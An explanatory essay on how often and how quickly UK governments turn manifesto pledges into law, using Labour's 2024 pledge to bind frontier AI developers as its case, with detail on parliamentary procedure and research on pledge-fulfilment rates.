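# How often, and how quickly, governments turn pledges to regulate technology into law

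## From manifesto promise to Act of Parliament

Political parties in most democracies campaign on promises, many of which require a change in the law. Some of these changes pass within a year or two, while others pass late, in a reduced form, or not at all. Promises to regulate a new technology are difficult to turn into law because the technology keeps changing while officials work out the rules.

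In its manifesto for the 2024 general election, the British Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. These models are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and people in the field call the most capable of them at any given time frontier AI. Labour won the election, but more than two years later, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, no such law exists. Commentators such as Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, are still urging the government to keep its promise. How likely is the government to pass such a law, and by when?

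### Starting from what usually happens

To estimate whether a pledge will become law, a forecaster first asks what usually happens to similar pledges. The share of comparable past cases in which an event happened is called the base rate, and the set of cases is called the reference class. The details of the pledge also matter, including who supports it, what ministers have lately said about it and which companies object. But they are a poor place to start, because almost any pledge has a good story for it and a good story against it, and a reader can't tell from a hopeful speech how many equally hopeful ones led nowhere.

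Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by the first of December. The builder's last 20 kitchens are a reference class, and if 6 of them were ready on the promised day, the base rate is 30%, however confident the builder sounds. Now suppose this kitchen involves moving a gas pipe. Five of the 20 did too, and only 1 of those 5 was ready on time, which gives 20%. The narrower class looks more like the current job, but its figure is much less reliable, because a different result for one kitchen would shift it by 20 points. News about the current job matters too. If the cabinets have already arrived, and the builder finished on time in 5 of the 9 past jobs where that happened early, the estimate rises to about 56%. If no past job had both a gas pipe and early cabinets, the forecaster has to judge how far to move from 30%, and in which direction.

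Possible reference classes for the AI pledge include all manifesto pledges, bills that a British government has announced, and earlier British promises to regulate a technology. The rates for these classes are measured from different points on the route to becoming law. A manifesto pledge still has the whole route to go, while an announced bill has already passed several of the stages where pledges stop. It helps to know the route before using any of these rates.

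### What a manifesto promise is worth

A manifesto has no legal force in the United Kingdom, so no court will order a minister to introduce a bill because the minister's party promised one. The remedy for a broken promise is political. The idea that a government ought to work through its manifesto is also fairly recent. *Age of Promises*, by Thackeray and Toye, recounts that Lord Salisbury's Conservative manifesto of 1900 made three promises, two of them rather vague. John Major counted 350 in the Conservative manifesto of 1992, and one academic count reached 452. Over the same century politicians came to see such lists as obligations, and other parties copied Labour's 1945 manifesto as a model.

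When hundreds of pledges compete, some will not be delivered. Norris, in *Manifestos still matter even though their promises aren't being delivered*, gives several reasons from recent British governments. A party without a majority bargains pledges away, as Theresa May's did when it dropped a change to pensions in return for the Democratic Unionist Party's support. Prime ministers leave office early. A large event such as Brexit takes up ministers' and officials' attention. Some pledges contradict each other or were not worked out properly before the election.

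Labour's AI pledge suffers from the lack of preparation, but hardly from the bargaining problem, because the party won a large majority in 2024. The manifesto identified the companies and promised that the rules would bind them, but left open what the rules would require. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, found nothing on the content in the government's first programme either. Vagueness is not always a fault, and Norris credits Margaret Thatcher in 1979 and Tony Blair in 1997 with sounding credible while avoiding detail that would limit their choices later. But a vague pledge leaves most of the policy work until after the election.

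Manifestos can still constrain ministers. In 2017 the Chancellor, Philip Hammond, dropped a rise in national insurance for the self-employed for fear of breaking a Conservative pledge not to raise it. But ministers could keep that pledge by doing nothing, whereas a pledge to legislate needs sustained work from many people.

### Winning a place in the programme

The responsible department has to turn the manifesto pledge into a policy. It usually publishes a green paper, which is a discussion document, then a white paper with firmer and more detailed proposals, and consults the public along the way. Nothing forces a government to do this quickly. According to Norris, ministers put off a green paper on social care five times during the Brexit years.

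The rest of the government has to agree too. According to the *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), the UK Cabinet Office's guide for civil servants working on bills, a Cabinet committee must approve the policy before the department can instruct the government's drafting lawyers, the Parliamentary Counsel. The Treasury must accept any cost. If a bill would put a new regulatory burden on digital technologies, the department should also check with a specialist team that it fits ministers' agreed principles for digital regulation. A pledge can be dropped during these discussions without anyone outside government learning why.

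A policy that has been agreed may still not reach Parliament as a bill, because parliamentary time is scarce. Government legislation tends to get no more than a third of the time in the Commons chamber, and often less. The Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee, a Cabinet committee chaired by the Leader of the House of Commons, rations that time. Departments bid to it for places in the legislative programme, the government's plan of bills for the coming session. A parliamentary session usually lasts about a year, as the UK government's *Legislative process* explains.

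The committee usually receives about twice as many bids as it has places, so roughly half fail in any one round. This rate doesn't apply directly to manifesto pledges, because a department can bid again and manifesto commitments get some priority. The committee asks whether the aim needs an Act or could be achieved another way, how urgent and politically important the bill is, and how far work on it has progressed. A politically important bill can win a place before the details are ready if the committee believes the department will finish in time.

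In the guide's example timetable, the committee invites bids nine to ten months before a session begins and reviews progress five to six months before, and Cabinet finalises the programme one month before. The present session opened on 13 May 2026. If it lasts a year, bidding for the next one would have begun in July or August 2026 on that timetable. A late bid is possible but needs a very strong case, because it will probably push out another bill.

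Ministers should not promise to legislate in the coming session until the committee has given the bill a place. Until then, the standard wording is that they will legislate "when parliamentary time allows". The phrase means that the bill has no confirmed slot, but ministers may use it only once they have collectively agreed the policy. A pledge worded this way should therefore be further along than one that ministers say they are still considering.

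The government publishes some bills in draft so that a committee of MPs, or a joint committee of both Houses, can examine the text before formal introduction. The committee needs at least three to four months, not counting long recesses, and the department must still bid for a place in a later session. The government chose this route for its ban on conversion practices in 2026, according to the list of bills from VODG, an association of disability charities. Publishing a draft can easily delay a pledge by a year. But it brings out objections while the text is easy to change, and the business committee views a bill more favourably if it has been published in draft.

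The session opens with the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads to both Houses. The speech is normally the first firm evidence outsiders get that a pledge has a place in the legislative programme. Its wording matters because ministers may name a bill, promise a draft or only express an intention. The committee keeps reviewing the programme during the year and may defer even a named bill to a later session if it is not ready or if something more urgent comes up.

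### Through the two Houses

A bill can start in either House and goes through five stages in each. First reading is a formality without debate. At second reading, normally at least two weekends later, members debate the principle of the bill. At committee stage they examine it clause by clause, and in the Commons a small committee of MPs usually does this after hearing evidence. Members can amend the bill again at report stage, and the House considers the whole bill for the last time at third reading. In the Commons, report stage and third reading usually happen on the same day.

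A government with a secure majority seldom loses a bill in the Commons, but its own rebels can make ministers weaken one. Delay is also a constant danger, because a bill that falls far enough behind can drop out of the programme. Every government amendment slows a bill, so ministers need the business committee's permission to table one.

Delay is so dangerous because any bill unfinished at the end of a session falls, and the government has to begin again from first reading, unless MPs vote to carry the bill over. It then resumes in the next session at the stage it had reached. Carry-over normally works only for a bill that is still in its first House, after second reading and before third. A carried-over bill must finish within 12 months of its first reading unless the House votes for an extension. The government normally carries over no more than two or three bills a year. No ordinary public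 bill has been carried over after reaching its second House, and no government bill of the usual kind has been carried past a general election. For the AI pledge, the next general election must come by August 2029.

The House of Lords is slower and less predictable. The government has no majority there and cannot impose a timetable on debate. By custom, two weekends pass before second reading, then 14 days before committee, another 14 before report, and three clear sitting days before third reading. That comes to a minimum of about six weeks, and the guide advises bill teams to expect longer.

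The Salisbury Convention protects manifesto bills in the House of Lords. It is also called the Salisbury-Addison Convention, after the Conservative and Labour leaders in the Lords in the 1940s. It grew out of the 1945 election, when Labour won the Commons by a wide margin but faced a House of Lords full of Conservative peers. According to *The Salisbury Addison Convention*, the Lords should not reject at second reading a government bill that has passed the Commons and carries out a manifesto commitment. In 2006, a joint committee of both Houses described a fuller version, under which peers also refrain from wrecking amendments and send the bill back in reasonable time. The convention is a custom that peers choose to follow, not a law, and they still invoke it. In the debate on the 2026 King's Speech, a senior government peer turned to the convention after telling the House that MPs "must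 always have the final say" (Parallel Parliament, *King's Speech*, 2026).

The convention would plainly cover an AI bill that placed duties on the developers of the most powerful models and did little else. If the bill also dealt with other subjects, such as copyright, peers could argue that voters had never endorsed parts of it. Either way, peers could still propose ordinary amendments. The convention also doesn't help a pledge that never becomes a bill, and most of the obstacles so far come before that point.

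If the second House amends the bill, it goes back to the first, and the two exchange amendments until they agree, a process known as ping-pong. The bill can fail through "double insistence", when one House insists on an amendment that the other has rejected, and the other rejects it again without offering an alternative. To avoid this, the government has to make a substantive concession, so a contested bill often survives in altered form.

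If the two Houses do not agree, the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 allow a bill that started in the Commons to become law without the Lords' consent. MPs must pass the bill again in the next session, with at least a year between its second reading the first time and its third reading the second time. The bill must also reach the Lords at least a month before each session ends. Governments very rarely use this procedure, and when an election is approaching, ministers may not have an extra year to turn a pledge into law.

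### After Royal Assent

Royal Assent, the monarch's formal agreement, turns the bill into an Act. No monarch has refused it since 1708, so no modern pledge has failed at this step.

An Act is primary legislation. Many Acts also let ministers make secondary legislation, meaning detailed regulations, mostly in the form of statutory instruments. Parliament can reject these but as a rule cannot amend them. Secondary legislation suits technology because the details date quickly. For instance, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the Lords in July 2026, would let a minister amend existing security rules, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Ministers who already hold a suitable power can act on a pledge by making binding rules without a new Act, which is one of the alternatives the business committee asks departments to consider. But if a pledge leads to an Act that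 consists largely of powers, companies face no new duty until a minister uses them.

An Act's provisions take legal effect at commencement, which is the day of Royal Assent unless the Act provides otherwise. In practice, its substantive parts should not start until at least two months later, and ministers often bring them in piece by piece through commencement orders. Rules that affect business normally start on 6 April or 1 October. Sometimes ministers never make the order. For example, no government has brought into force the Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of the holiday within a single week of April. Anyone forecasting when a pledge will become law therefore has to choose whether to count the day of Royal Assent or the day a company first has to obey a rule.

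## How researchers decide whether a pledge was kept

Political scientists who study election promises assess whether the government did what its party promised, not whether a law received Royal Assent or came into force. Passing an Act is only one way to keep a promise, so forecasters need to account for this difference before using these studies as a base rate for legislation.

The largest comparative dataset belongs to the Comparative Party Pledges Project, whose members had been studying parties in individual countries and then agreed on common definitions so that they could compare results. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues describe how a researcher lists the pledges in a manifesto, then checks each one against what the government did. A rival method, which McMillan (2019) re-examines in *The Meaning of Mandates*, compares how much a manifesto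 emphasises a subject with how much the government later spends on it. That can show whether a party's priorities survived the election, but not whether any particular promise became law.

### Which sentences count as pledges

A statement counts as a pledge if it commits the party to one specific action or outcome, and if evidence could later show whether that action or outcome happened. Thomson and colleagues accept firm commitments such as "we will" and "we promise to", and softer ones such as "we support", as long as the party backs the action unequivocally. They classify "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" as rhetoric, despite its firm wording, because no evidence could settle whether it had happened.

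Urban and Feldman use much the same test in *The Future of Promise Tracking*. They founded GovTracker, a website that followed the British government's promises, and they call a usable promise "verifiable". A promise to deliver three million apprenticeships by 2020 qualifies because official statistics give the number, but a promise to reduce loneliness doesn't. The Conservatives' 2017 promise of a strong economy also fails the test, because inflation, credit ratings and other measures can conflict, and the party never chose between them.

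Trackers disagree more over soft wording. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, rated the 2019 Conservative manifesto in *Taking stock of the Conservative manifesto* (Nickson, Atkins and colleagues, 2021). It left out merely aspirational statements, such as the party's "belief" that the BBC should fund television licences for the over-75s. A sentence that begins "we support" could therefore count as a pledge in the academic project but not in the think tank's.

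They can also differ over how many pledges one sentence contains. The same manifesto promised to bring a ban on ivory sales into force and to extend it to other ivory-bearing species. The project's definition allows one action per pledge, so this counts as two pledges, but the institute gave it a single rating.

Researchers have tested how far trained people agree on which statements count as pledges. Thomson and colleagues gave nine researchers part of the Canadian Conservative Party's 2008 manifesto, and between them the nine marked 99 statements as pledges. On average, two researchers both marked 74% of the 99. This is a strict measure, because a statement marked by only one researcher lowers the score of every pair. Separate tests within countries gave higher figures of 80% in Ireland, 87% in Spain, 88% in the Netherlands and 94% in Sweden. Researchers studying the United States and the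 United Kingdom together reached 84%, though with a broader definition of a pledge.

Disagreement over which statements count as pledges can change the final score. Suppose a government kept 60 of the 73 pledges that two coders both marked, which is 82%. If it kept only half of the 26 disputed ones, a coder who included them all would report 74%. The article *Narrow but underdetermined* uses examples from a real coding exercise to argue that the narrow definition of a pledge only appears to remove the coder's discretion. The words of a promise often leave open what would count as keeping it.

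### Fully, partially or not fulfilled

In the second step, the researcher classifies each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. Depending on the pledge, the evidence may be a law, a ministerial decree, a budget or other data. If none of these is available, the researcher uses secondary sources.

Thomson and colleagues tested this step too. Seven researchers independently rated 40 randomly chosen pledges, five from each of eight countries. Across the 21 pairs of researchers, ratings agreed 93% of the time. But the specialist on each country had already collected the evidence, translated it where necessary and given it to the other six without revealing a verdict. The 93% therefore measures how consistently researchers judged the same evidence, but not whether they would have collected the same evidence on their own.

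Finding the evidence can be the harder part. Urban and Feldman found no sign of progress on 18% of the promises they followed, and they could not tell whether ministers had done nothing or had acted without announcing it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in *Broken promises?* (2025) that 12 of the first 51 pledges it examined from Labour's 2024 manifesto were difficult or impossible to rate, because the wording was unclear or details were missing. For example, Labour had promised to train "thousands more" midwives without giving a baseline.

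The rules are easier to judge on real cases. Three of these come from the 2019 Conservative manifesto, and the fourth is invented.

At the first step, Nickson and colleagues dropped the party's promise to strengthen the country's "global position in higher education", because reasonable people would disagree about what a global position is and what would strengthen it.

It also promised a railcard for veterans. The government introduced one in November 2020, with a one-third discount. The pledge was fully fulfilled without a new Act.

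The manifesto also promised tougher sentences for animal cruelty. It gave no figure, but anyone can check whether the maximum sentence rose. The Animal Welfare (Sentencing) Act, which received Royal Assent in April 2021, raised it, so this pledge was also fully fulfilled, in this case by the Act itself.

If a party promises to cut a tax rate from 20% to 15% and in office cuts it to 17.5%, the pledge is partially fulfilled, because the government moved in the promised direction but stopped halfway.

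For Italy and Spain, the project's data record only whether a pledge was at least partially fulfilled, so the main analyses use that threshold for every country. By that measure, the railcard, the sentencing Act and the half-sized tax cut count equally as successes. Labour's promise of binding rules for AI developers would pass the first step, because researchers can check whether a rule is binding, and rules made under an existing Act might count as keeping it.

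Urban and Feldman would score the tax cut differently. They advise against any status for compromises, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a policy is a weaker version of the promise or a different policy. They count a promise as complete only when the government has done exactly what it said, and as broken only when ministers drop it or act against it. A cut to 17.5% would therefore stay "in progress" until ministers ruled out going further. A promise to legislate is complete when the law passes, not when a minister announces or introduces a bill.

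The researchers' caution over the word "broken" came from experience. In September 2017 the Labour Party declared that the Conservatives had broken a promise to cap energy prices, but a week later Theresa May announced a bill to cap them.

### One manifesto, several scores

The Institute for Government's ratings describe progress towards a promise while the government is still in office. "Completed" means the government has done what it promised. "On track" includes money that ministers have allocated but not yet spent, numerical targets they will probably meet, and promises not to do something, provided ministers haven't yet broken them. "Underway" covers real steps that have not produced a result, such as a consultation or a bill still in Parliament. "At risk" means the government will probably fall short.

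In spring 2021 the institute rated 57 of the 287 pledges (20%) as completed. Including the 80 pledges on track raises the figure to 48%.

Volunteers at Vote for Policies, a voter information website, used looser rules for their Policy Tracker, which followed the 2017 Conservative manifesto. They counted almost any "we will" statement as a promise, though they admitted that some were hard to measure, and rated each one as not started, in progress, done or broken. They also read wording literally, so for a promise to "seek to" replicate the European Union's trade agreements, they looked for evidence of an attempt.

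When the 2019 election ended that government, the volunteers had marked 29% of its promises as fulfilled and another 55% as in progress. An academic count of the same manifesto found that 69% were fulfilled. Fraser McMillan, writing in The Conversation (2019), attributes the difference to how the volunteers categorised pledges and to the more subjective statements on their list. A vague promise is hard to mark as fulfilled, so it tends to stay in progress. One result can't be converted into the other because the two lists contain different promises.

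When the researchers weighted each pledge by how much voters cared about it, the share kept in the academic count fell from 69% to 48%. The government had, for instance, kept a promise to give parents maps of school buildings but missed its target for net migration. PoliticsHome, which attributes the study to Mellon and colleagues, adds that ministers carried out only four of the ten pledges the public thought most important. The weighted figure is easy to misreport. The New World's headline, *Tories failed on half their 2017 manifesto pledges, researchers find*, reads as a plain count of promises, but by that count the party had kept more than two thirds.

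The date of the count matters as much as the scheme. *The 2019 Conservative manifesto half-time analysis* (Urban, 2021) repeated the institute's exercise about eight months later, with the same 287 pledges and nearly the same ratings.

| Rating | Spring 2021 | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 57 | 76 |
| On track | 80 | 81 |
| Underway | 75 | 65 |
| Yet to start | 55 | 24 |
| At risk or delayed | 17 | 30 |
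| Abandoned or suspended | 3 | 11 |

The share of pledges completed or on track rose from 48% to 55%, but the number in the last two rows also roughly doubled, from 20 to 41, as undecided pledges moved in both directions. A good rating can also be reversed. In spring the institute rated the promise to raise the defence budget by 0.5% above inflation each year as on track, but by December the government had abandoned it.

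Deadlines also complicate the rating, because the defensible verdict on a pledge can change before it is due. The Conservatives' promise of 40 new hospitals within ten years received three different verdicts, each defensible at the time. The institute rated it as underway in spring 2021 and at risk that December. The King's Fund, a health think tank, looked again after February 2024 and answered "No", but noted that the target date was 2030.

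By spring 2021 the government had finished a consultation on its promise to ban imports of hunting trophies from endangered animals but, as far as the institute could find, had done nothing more. A researcher who stopped counting then would have to record the promise as "not fulfilled", although the government still had years in which to act. Statisticians call this a censored case, meaning that observation ended before the outcome was known. A study that treats censored cases as failures will underestimate the share of promises that are eventually kept. Leaving them out creates a different error, because the remaining promises are disproportionately the quick and easy ones.

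### Why a fulfilment rate is not an enactment rate

A fulfilment rate mixes promises that need an Act with promises that don't. Of the 8,547 pledges by governing parties in the project's data, 755 were promises to keep things as they were. Governments at least partially kept 89% of those, presumably often by leaving the law alone. Nickson and colleagues noticed the same thing in Britain, where many of the pledges that the Johnson government had already completed involved spending money, holding a review or refraining from something.

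The share of all pledges a government keeps can differ widely from the share it keeps of those that need legislation. Suppose a government at least partially keeps 80 of its 100 pledges, and 40 of the 100 need an Act. If it keeps all 60 of the others, it has kept only 20 of the 40, or 50%. If all 20 of its failures are among the others, it has kept all 40, or 100%. If only 20 of the 100 pledges need an Act, the possible range for those is zero to 100%.

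The score also doesn't show whether a law took effect. Parliament had already passed the Ivory Act in 2018 when the party promised, in 2019, to bring it into force. In March 2021 the government was still consulting on how to implement it. The Care Act 2014 allowed for a cap on what people pay for social care, but seven years later ministers had still not set its level.

The score does not measure how long a government took to keep a pledge. A government that keeps a pledge in its first month gets the same score as one that keeps it in its last. If a successor government passes the law two years later, the first government's score is still "not fulfilled".

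Promises to legislate are probably harder to keep than promises to leave things alone or hold a review, because legislation is slow. But they can be easier to keep than promises to achieve results, such as building a certain number of homes, so the enactment rate is not necessarily lower than the fulfilment rate. Full Fact points out that a government with a healthy majority can introduce a bill and pass it fairly easily, and that some of Labour's 2024 pledges required no more than that. By September 2025 it had rated 80 pledges, chosen partly because they were Labour's own priorities, and only three appeared off track: building 1.5 million homes in England, ending the use of hotels for asylum seekers, and restoring development spending to 0.7% of national income. None of the three depended mainly on getting a bill through Parliament.

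## How often governing parties keep their pledges

Researchers who check promises one at a time find that governing parties keep more of them than most people expect. The size of the difference depends on the country, the kind of government, and whether a half-kept promise counts. In 2024, 75% of Britons thought that elected parties break most or all of their promises, according to Full Fact's *Government Tracker FAQs*. Thomson and colleagues cite a survey of 33 countries. In 31 of them, more people disagreed than agreed that their MPs try to keep election promises.

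### The comparative record

The largest comparison, published by Thomson and colleagues in 2017, covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. The detailed counts come from an earlier manuscript of the study, which is free to read. It covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns and reaches the same main conclusions.

In the manuscript, parties that entered government at least partially kept 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59%. Excluding the 755 pledges to leave things as they were, which are easier to keep, the figure is 4,373 of 7,792, or 56%. The 56% figure is the fairer comparison for a promise to impose new rules on AI developers, because that is a promise of change.

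Rates differ widely between countries. In the manuscript, British governing parties at least partially kept 494 of 575 pledges (86%), the highest rate for any country. Single-party governments in Sweden kept a similar share, 112 of 129 (87%), but a Swedish coalition kept only 92 of 135 (68%). Ireland, Bulgaria, Austria and Italy had the lowest rates. In their summary of the published article, Thomson and colleagues put the average for the US president's party at just over 60%. Individual governments can differ even more. *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges* reports that the British Conservatives kept more than 90% of their pledges between 1987 and 1992, while Austria's Freedom Party, which entered a coalition government after the 1999 election, had only 24% of its commitments enacted by the end of the parliamentary term in 2002.

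Governments also keep some of the losing parties' promises. In Germany, they at least partially carried out 45% of opposition parties' promises. Sometimes the winning party had made the same promise, and sometimes the policy was so uncontroversial that any party would have adopted it. So a kept pledge is not always evidence that the pledge influenced the government. British governments carry out a smaller share of opposition promises, which fits a system where the winner takes nearly all the power.

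### What predicts a kept promise

Thomson and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of keeping a promise change with each feature of a government while the others stay the same. Their main models cover 7,059 promises of change by governing parties.

The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as percentages. A pledge with an 80% chance of being kept has odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.34 lowers those odds by about two thirds, to 1.36 to 1, so the chance falls by 22 percentage points, to 58%.

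| Feature | Odds ratio | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition with a majority | 0.34 | Single party with a majority |
| Coalition without a majority | 0.28 | Single party with a majority |
| Single party without a majority | 1.46 | Single party with a majority |
| Each extra year in office | 1.44 | One year less |
| Each extra point of economic growth | 1.12 | One point less |
| In opposition at the election, but with past experience of office | 0.75 (not significant) | Party already in office |
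| In opposition, with no experience of office | 0.54 | Party already in office |
| Party holds the premiership (from a model with more controls) | 1.85 | Party does not |

The manuscript's text puts the odds for majority coalitions 76% below those for single-party majorities, but the table's ratio of 0.34 means 66% lower. The table is almost certainly right, because the underlying coefficient of −1.09 also gives 0.34. For coalitions without a majority, the text and the table both give 72%.

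The biggest difference in how often parties keep their pledges is between those that govern alone and those that share power. Having a majority in parliament matters much less. Single-party minority governments did at least as well as single-party majorities, though their small advantage was no longer statistically significant with more controls. These minority governments were relatively strong. Outside the United States there were 11 of them, each formed by the largest party in parliament, with 45% of the seats on average.

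Controlling the relevant ministry did not make a coalition party detectably more likely to keep a pledge. Ideological distance between coalition partners, a second chamber, a federal system and EU membership also had no detectable effect. The odds of a party keeping a pledge nearly doubled if another coalition partner had made a similar one. Economic growth made parties more likely to keep their pledges overall, but this effect disappeared among single-party governments, so a weak economy is a poor reason to think a British pledge less likely to be kept.

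The coalition result is hard to read as cause and effect because Britain has mostly had single-party governments and Austria coalitions, so the type of government is hard to separate from everything else about a country. When the researchers compared governments only with others in the same country, the coalition penalty remained in the simpler model but lost significance once they also controlled for who held the premiership and a few other factors. They suggest that there may be too little variation within countries to tell, or that single-party governments do better simply because they always hold the premiership.

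Parties don't seem to promise less when they foresee trouble, at least not by enough to even out the rates. US Republican platforms regularly promised a constitutional amendment to ban abortion, which needed majorities that the party had no realistic hope of winning. Such a promise can still show supporters where the party stands, or give it something to trade away in negotiations. This is a reason to treat any pledge with some care, because the party may have had uses for it other than carrying it out.

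Labour's position after the 2024 election was favourable on most of these measures. It governs alone with a large majority and can stay in office for five years. Its only disadvantage is that it made its promises from opposition, though with plenty of past experience in government. Taken at face value, the odds ratio of 0.75 would lower the British rate of 86% to about 82%. A forecaster who knew nothing else would therefore put the chance that Labour at least partially keeps a given pledge at around 80%, but there are good reasons to go lower.

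### How far the British figure still applies

The 86% covers only the Labour government of 1974 to 1979 and the four Conservative governments from 1979 to 1997, so it is not direct evidence about Tony Blair or any later prime minister. Schneider and Thomson also report 86% for Britain in *Globalization and Promissory Representation*, which includes all 57 governments, so the larger dataset does not seem to have changed the British result.

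The age of the evidence alone may not be a serious defect, because the manuscript finds no consistent difference between decades once other factors are held constant. A change of prime minister mid-term need not stop a government from keeping its pledges either. John Major replaced Margaret Thatcher in 1990, midway through the 1987 to 1992 government, which kept over 90% of its pledges. Labour also changed prime minister mid-term, in July 2026, and Andy Burnham has said he is "going to work to the 2024 manifesto", according to Full Fact's *Government Tracker*. One handover in 1990 is thin evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that Burnham's arrival cancelled Labour's promises.

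The kind of promises those governments made is a bigger worry. Four of the five were Conservative, and the kept promises that Thomson and colleagues highlight are tax cuts (particularly for high earners), the sale of public housing and the privatisation of state companies. Most of these involve the state doing less. A party that promises to do more, by placing duties on private companies, may not have the same success.

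Schneider and Thomson find that governing parties keep fewer promises when their country is more integrated into the world economy, though the effect is weaker for right-wing parties. They propose three explanations. International shocks can make a promise unaffordable, as when recession pushed George H. W. Bush into breaking his promise of no new taxes. Trade and investment treaties can rule out a policy, often without anyone realising until ministers try to carry it out. Companies that operate across borders can also lobby against a policy or threaten to move elsewhere. The French Socialists, for example, won in 1981 on nationalisation and redistribution, then turned to policies that suited international investors better.

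Labour's AI pledge is especially exposed to this last pressure because a centre-left party made it and it targets a few companies that can choose where to do business. But Schneider and Thomson measure how open a whole country is, and they do not test whether promises aimed at multinational companies fail more often than others. Their result is therefore a reason to lower the estimated chance that Labour keeps its pledge, but it does not show by how much.

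### The 2017 manifesto and what voters cared about

The best later evidence for Britain is a count of the pledges in the 2017 Conservative manifesto. Theresa May's government kept 69% of them, or 48% when they are weighted by importance to voters. The unweighted figure is 17 points below the older British rate.

May's government lasted only two and a half years, compared with an average of about four and a half for the five earlier governments, which may account for much of that gap. If each missing year divides the odds by 1.44, as in the manuscript's main model, two fewer years would lower 86% to about 75%. This is only a rough guide, because among single-party governments alone, the short-lived ones did not do significantly worse. A Canadian Liberal government that lasted little more than a year still kept 72% of its pledges at least partially.

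*Which Promises Actually Matter?* (Mellon 2021) weighted promises using a conjoint experiment, a type of survey in which people choose between packages whose contents vary at random. Their choices show how much each item matters to them, even if they could not put a number on it. With these weights, promises about the EU counted seven times as much as in a plain tally, promises about immigration counted six times as much, and miscellaneous administrative promises counted less than half as much.

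Cowley shows in *The Professor Will See You Now* that a few pledges strongly affect the weighted score. The public thought four of the manifesto's 258 pledges mattered most: leaving the EU, leaving the single market, leaving the customs union, and cutting annual net immigration below 100,000. These four make up under 2% of the pledges but almost 30% of the weight, and May's government delivered none of them. Had it delivered all four, the weighted score would have been roughly 78%, higher than the unweighted score.

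Three of the four promises were also carried out, but late. Britain left the EU seven weeks after the election that ended the count, and it left the single market and the customs union at the end of 2020. The weighted score is a fair measure of what voters got from that government, but it is less suited to forecasting whether a promise will ever be carried out, because it makes the big promises look less reliable than they turned out to be.

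I know of no survey that has rated a promise to regulate AI companies on such a scale, but its importance was hardly comparable to Brexit's.

However, it was harder to carry out than the average administrative promise, and few voters would have noticed if ministers had neglected it. A pledge of this kind has neither the ease that helps governments keep small promises nor the public pressure that kept Brexit on the agenda.

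Mellon equates the 21-point drop to 1.3 standard deviations of the completion rates in comparative studies, which makes one standard deviation about 16 points. Governments' rates commonly differ by that much, so any single rate is only a rough guide for forecasting.

### The 2019 and 2024 manifestos

Urban's count of the 2019 Conservative manifesto found 55% of its 287 pledges completed or on track in December 2021. Another 89 were underway or not yet begun, and the parliament ran until 2024. If ministers had completed all of those and everything on track, they would have kept 246 pledges, or 86%, the same as the rate for 1974 to 1997. The older rate also counts partly kept pledges, so the comparison is a little unfair to the later government. Even so, the government would have had to keep nearly all of its remaining pledges to match that rate.

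Urban attributes many of the failures to promises that could not all be kept. The party had promised to cut debt, not to borrow for day-to-day spending, and not to raise the main rates of income tax, National Insurance or VAT, while also promising to reform social care and improve public services. The pandemic made these promises harder to keep, but Urban argues that they conflicted from the start.

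Full Fact runs the most detailed tracker of Labour's 2024 manifesto pledges. Its fact checkers went through the manifesto line by line and found nearly 300 measurable pledges. They began mainly with those Labour had called priorities, then added others, including some the government made after the election. By late November 2026, they had rated 95 pledges.

| Status | Pledges |
|---|---|
| Achieved | 24 |
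| Appears on track | 17 |
| In progress | 22 |
| Appears off track | 6 |
| Not kept | 6 |
| Unclear or disputed | 5 |
| Wait and see | 11 |
| Under review | 4 |

Labour's score depends on how the pledges are counted. It has achieved 25% of the 95, or 43% if the pledges on track are included. Of the 30 with a final verdict, it has achieved 80%. That looks close to the older British rate, but it overstates the government's performance because many of the early successes were pledges ministers could meet quickly, such as ordering a review of sentencing or ending the Rwanda asylum scheme. The final score would be 25% if every open pledge failed and 94% if every one succeeded.

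Six pledges now appear off track, up from three of the 80 that Full Fact had rated by September 2025. But one of those three, the promise to stop housing asylum seekers in hotels, is back to "in progress". Full Fact's choice of pledges may also make the record look worse than the whole manifesto would. If the 2017 pattern holds, the promises that matter most to voters are the hardest for governments to keep on time.

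The change of prime minister adds some uncertainty. Full Fact tracks Labour's promises rather than Keir Starmer's, so they stay on its list under Burnham. If ministers alter a pledge, Full Fact marks the original as not kept and may track the new version separately. Four pledges are under review: the ban on new coal licences, the ban on new oil and gas licences, an Energy Independence Act, and the fastest growth in the G7. In July 2026, Burnham promised to present a ten-year plan later in the year, which could replace some older commitments.

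### Promises to regulate

Very little research separates promises to regulate from other promises. In six of the 12 countries, Thomson and colleagues sorted pledges into types such as tax cuts and expanded programmes, and their main findings held when they accounted for these types. But their manuscript gives no fulfilment rate for promises to regulate an industry. The remaining evidence is indirect or based on small numbers.

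By December 2021 the government had abandoned or suspended 11 pledges from its 2019 manifesto, and none was a promise to regulate an industry. They concerned things like debt, pensions, defence spending, broadband and tree planting. Nine health pledges were at risk, also because of money and physical targets, including the promises of more nurses and shorter waits. Regulation costs the Treasury little, so pledges to regulate may avoid the most common reason pledges fail. But a pledge to legislate can also fail without being abandoned, by staying "underway" until the parliament ends.

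In Full Fact's list, seven of the 95 pledges would place new duties or limits on businesses. Labour has achieved four of them:

- ending the legal sale of cigarettes to the next generation
- setting up an independent football regulator
- abolishing "no fault" evictions by landlords
- giving regulators power to bring criminal charges against water companies that persistently break the law

New protections for people buying resold tickets are in progress, and Full Fact is waiting to judge the 2030 phase-out of new petrol and diesel cars. It has marked the seventh pledge, to implement Labour's plan for workers' rights in full, as not kept. Parliament passed an Employment Rights Act in December 2025, after ministers dropped their promise of protection from unfair dismissal from the first day in a job. By the academic standard, the pledge would very probably count as partially fulfilled. If so,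 Labour has at least partially kept five of the seven pledges within two and a half years, a much faster pace than for all 95 pledges.

Seven cases are too few for a base rate, since a different result in one would move the share by 14 points. Choosing which pledges to include also takes judgement. The two pledges on coal, oil and gas licences restrict an industry too, but ministers can keep them by not issuing licences. The AI pledge is not among the 95.

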